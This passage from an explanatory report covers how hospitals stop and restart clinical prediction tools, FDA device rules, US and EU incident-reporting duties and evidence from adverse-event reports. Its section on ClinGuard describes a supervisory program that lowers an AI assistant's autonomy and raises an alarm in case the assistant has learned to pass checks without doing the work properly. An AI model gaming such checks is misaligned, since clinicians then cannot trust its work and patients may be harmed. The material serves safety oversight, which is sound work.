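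In one workable arrangement, any nurse or doctor could request a stop, and a named senior clinician on duty would decide. That clinician should be able to hide the alerts on one ward or across the whole hospital without asking the manufacturer. Three kinds of evidence would justify an immediate stop: faulty data that affect many patients, a sudden jump in the number of alerts, or a serious injury after an alert that came from a fault likely to recur. If the death rate has risen over several months, the decision can wait for a meeting the next day. Whoever stops the tool would have to tell every affected ward, start the substitute and record the reason for the stop.

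Restarting a prediction tool needs more care than stopping it. A group that includes ward staff and safety specialists should decide whether to restart it during the day, after someone has found the fault or ruled one out. A hospital could rehearse this proposed arrangement as it would a failure of its electronic records.

### An automatic downgrade

Software could make some of these decisions faster than people. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose a supervisory program for AI assistants that arrange care, for example by sending referral papers when a patient moves from hospital to a nursing facility. The assistant works at one of three levels. At level 0 it only drafts actions, at level 1 a person must approve each action, and at level 2 it can complete certain low-risk administrative tasks alone. If warning signs appear, the program lowers the level and hands the remaining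 work to people.

| | Signals judged on arrival | Signals judged over a window |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | An overdue task, a failed delivery, a missing acknowledgement, several blocked actions close together | Differences between patient groups, changes in the input data, signs that staff are tired of alerts |
| Method | The program evaluates each event as it arrives | A cumulative-sum chart compares recent results with those from a silent period |
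| Effect | Lowers the level, with a target of seconds, and can stop an action in progress | Lowers the level but can't stop an action in progress |

The program also raises an alarm if it has approved everything the assistant proposed for a long time, because the assistant may have learned to pass the checks without doing the work properly.

Nobody has tested ClinGuard in live care. The researchers ran it on simulated patients and old hospital records, and planted five kinds of fault, such as an invented policy number or out-of-date patient data. It caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the simulated records and 87.4% of 500 in the real ones. They derived these faults from the program's own rules, so the results are little evidence of how well it catches mistakes that occur naturally. The kill switch worked in about a tenth of a millisecond. No proposed action passed every check, partly because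 the records lacked required forms, so the tests couldn't show how well the program approves appropriate actions. A randomized trial at Duke University's hospitals is planned.

When ClinGuard lowers the assistant's level, a person takes over the paperwork, but when a sepsis tool goes silent, nobody takes over unless the hospital has assigned someone. A hospital might step down a deterioration score in a similar way, from automatic calls to the rapid response team, to alerts for the nurse, to silent mode, with a message to staff at each step.

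Software should withdraw a score immediately if it was calculated from another patient's data, because a doctor may act on it within minutes. Automatic withdrawal is much less useful when the signal is a rise in deaths. If the evidence took five months to build up, an hour's discussion before acting on it does little harm, and the people in the discussion may know that the hospital has just started to admit sicker patients, which could explain the rise.

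### When US law treats a tool as a medical device

US reporting requirements for hospitals depend on whether the tool is legally a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software does not count as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must also work with ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice.

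The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The earlier guidance treated urgency as a reason for failing the third criterion. FDA moved most of that language to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. At a public meeting in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff said that urgency now counts only under the fourth criterion. Several examples in the guidance still mention urgency under both criteria, which National Law Review suggests may be an oversight.

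The change makes little difference to emergency tools, because software that fails any one of the criteria is a device. FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke and sends an alert, software that checks hourly heart rates and oxygen levels for signs of deterioration, and software that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

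The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. Unlike the 2016 law, the guidance is not legally binding.

FDA also argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, citing only a 2004 conference paper on automation. The newer experiments described earlier only partly support this claim. But the case for regulation doesn't depend on it, because listing the reasons for a recommendation on the screen can't protect the patient if the clinician has no time to read them.

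### Reporting duties in the United States

For software that is a device, the duties in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* are as follows.

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
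| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or one that FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |

Hospitals must also send an annual summary by 1 January. The manufacturer's duty applies to information from any source that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event, and the manufacturer must investigate each event and evaluate its cause, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*

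The reporting rules apply if the device may have contributed to the injury, even without proof that it caused it. They count user error as one way a device can contribute. If the woman with heart failure nearly died from the fluid she got after a false alert, her hospital would probably have to tell the manufacturer, even though the charge nurse and the protocol also played a part.

The rules would catch the other two routes to harm less often. When a low score delays treatment, staff would have to realize that the score influenced them. When false alerts about other patients keep a nurse from a bleeding patient, the hospital would have to connect his injury with those alerts.

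Near misses can also go unreported. Adam Hart refused to give the fluid, so if his refusal prevented any injury, his hospital would not have had to report anything. Hospitals may report malfunctions but don't have to. The manufacturer must report dangerous malfunctions, but a malfunction means that the device didn't perform as intended. If a sepsis model is expected to be right in one alert out of five, it is unclear whether a single false alert counts as a malfunction.

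### Changing the model after an injury

A manufacturer may need the FDA's permission before it corrects a regulated model, which can delay the correction. To avoid this delay, the manufacturer can describe future updates in a change-control plan and have the FDA authorize the plan with the device. It can then make those updates without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes not described in the plan can still require an application.

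A plan that covers regular retraining would let the manufacturer retrain soon after an injury, but it might not cover a new input that identifies patients with heart failure. The hospital doesn't have to wait for either change, because it can change its own treatment protocol. Even if the manufacturer follows its plan exactly, retraining on records that the model has altered can make the model more dangerous.

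### What EU law requires

In the European Union, Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national authority. They have 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if it involves a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health, and two days if it is a serious public health threat. Member states must encourage hospitals and health professionals to report incidents, and national laws can require them to.

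Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. This duty suits prediction tools well because a manufacturer could have to report a rise in minor injuries after alerts even if no single injury was serious. But the manufacturer can detect the rise only if it knows how many injuries to expect, and hospitals hold most of that information.

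Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will also require providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. If the system is a medical device, the reporting duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination, because the device rules already cover injuries. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation, so retraining the model straight after a death could break this rule.

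Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers patients, it must report this and suspend use. The article doesn't cover cases where suspending the system would also endanger patients.

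These AI Act duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### What existing reports reveal

US reports on AI-enabled devices often don't show whether AI contributed to the problem. An analysis in npj Digital Medicine (2024) examined 429 such reports. The problem was potentially related to AI in 108 (25%), and another 148 (34%) didn't include enough information to tell.

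Researchers analysed 266 reports on machine-learning devices that the FDA received between 2015 and October 2021. A single mammography device accounted for 184 of them. Faulty or missing input data contributed to 82% of the events, and algorithm errors contributed to about 9%. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, while hospitals and other care facilities filed only 11.

The researchers also compared technical problems with problems in how people used the devices. Patients were harmed in 33 of the 248 events that involved technical problems (13%) and in 10 of the 18 that involved use problems (56%), so use problems were about four times as likely to be harmful. In one case, two users accidentally changed a treatment plan, and the radiation reached the wrong part of the patient's body.

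Part of this difference may come from the reporting rules. A manufacturer must report certain malfunctions even if nobody was hurt, but a mistake in using a device that works properly is usually reportable only after an injury. Harmless mistakes would then be missing from the database, which would make mistakes look more dangerous than they are. The finding is still a good reason to investigate how staff used a tool as well as whether the software worked. It can't show how often sepsis alerts injure patients, because most of the reports were about imaging devices.

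Hospitals can also report outside the regulator's system. In August 2026 ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organization, added a route for AI errors to its reporting network. The route also covers errors that staff caught before they reached a patient, which US rules don't oblige hospitals to report. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's experts investigate each case, tell the sender what they found, and publish a warning if they identify a wider danger.

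ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed to be wrong or misleading, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output. The survey was small and recorded opinions, and the tool respondents encountered most often was software that writes notes, not software that predicts emergencies. But if a third of safety specialists aren't sure whether they have seen an AI error, busy ward staff will probably miss many errors.

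### Would mandatory reporting produce evidence or noise?

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that some failures are too rare for one hospital to recognize. Suppose a software update causes one unexplained injury a year at each of 700 hospitals. Even if staff report only 5% of these injuries, a central database receives 35 similar reports a year, and its operators can warn every hospital. Voluntary reporting could do the same, but it depends on people who have little time and may fear blame. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) lists both a culture of blame and poor recognition and reporting of harm among its ten main safety concerns for the year.

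Sceptics can reply that the US already has mandatory reporting, and a third of the reports in the 2024 analysis were too vague to show whether AI was involved. A broader duty to report might mostly produce more vague reports. Staff who fear a penalty could also report every death that followed an alert, even though many intensive care patients die whatever the software predicts. Reviewers would then spend their time on cases that don't help them identify harm caused by the software.

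The number of reports also doesn't measure how common an injury is. If one tool has 40 reports from 2 million alerts and another has 10 from 100,000, the second has five times as many reports per alert. Even this comparison could mislead, since one tool's users may be more willing to report.

The two sides are right about different kinds of harm. Reports work well for faults that leave a recognizable trace, such as a unit error or an update that mixes up patients, because a few detailed cases are enough to prompt a search for the cause, but they work badly when a tool slightly raises the death rate. A duty to report would not have revealed the extra deaths in the kidney-alert trial, because nobody could tell which patients would have lived without the alert.

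A mandatory report would be more useful if software filled in most of it. A good prediction log holds the technical details, so a nurse would only need to add what happened to the patient and what staff would have done without the tool. If manufacturers also had to publish how many alerts each version had sent, investigators could compare reports per alert as well as total reports. Both ideas are untested. A regulator could try them first with a few hospitals and one type of tool, then check how many reports led to a confirmed fault.
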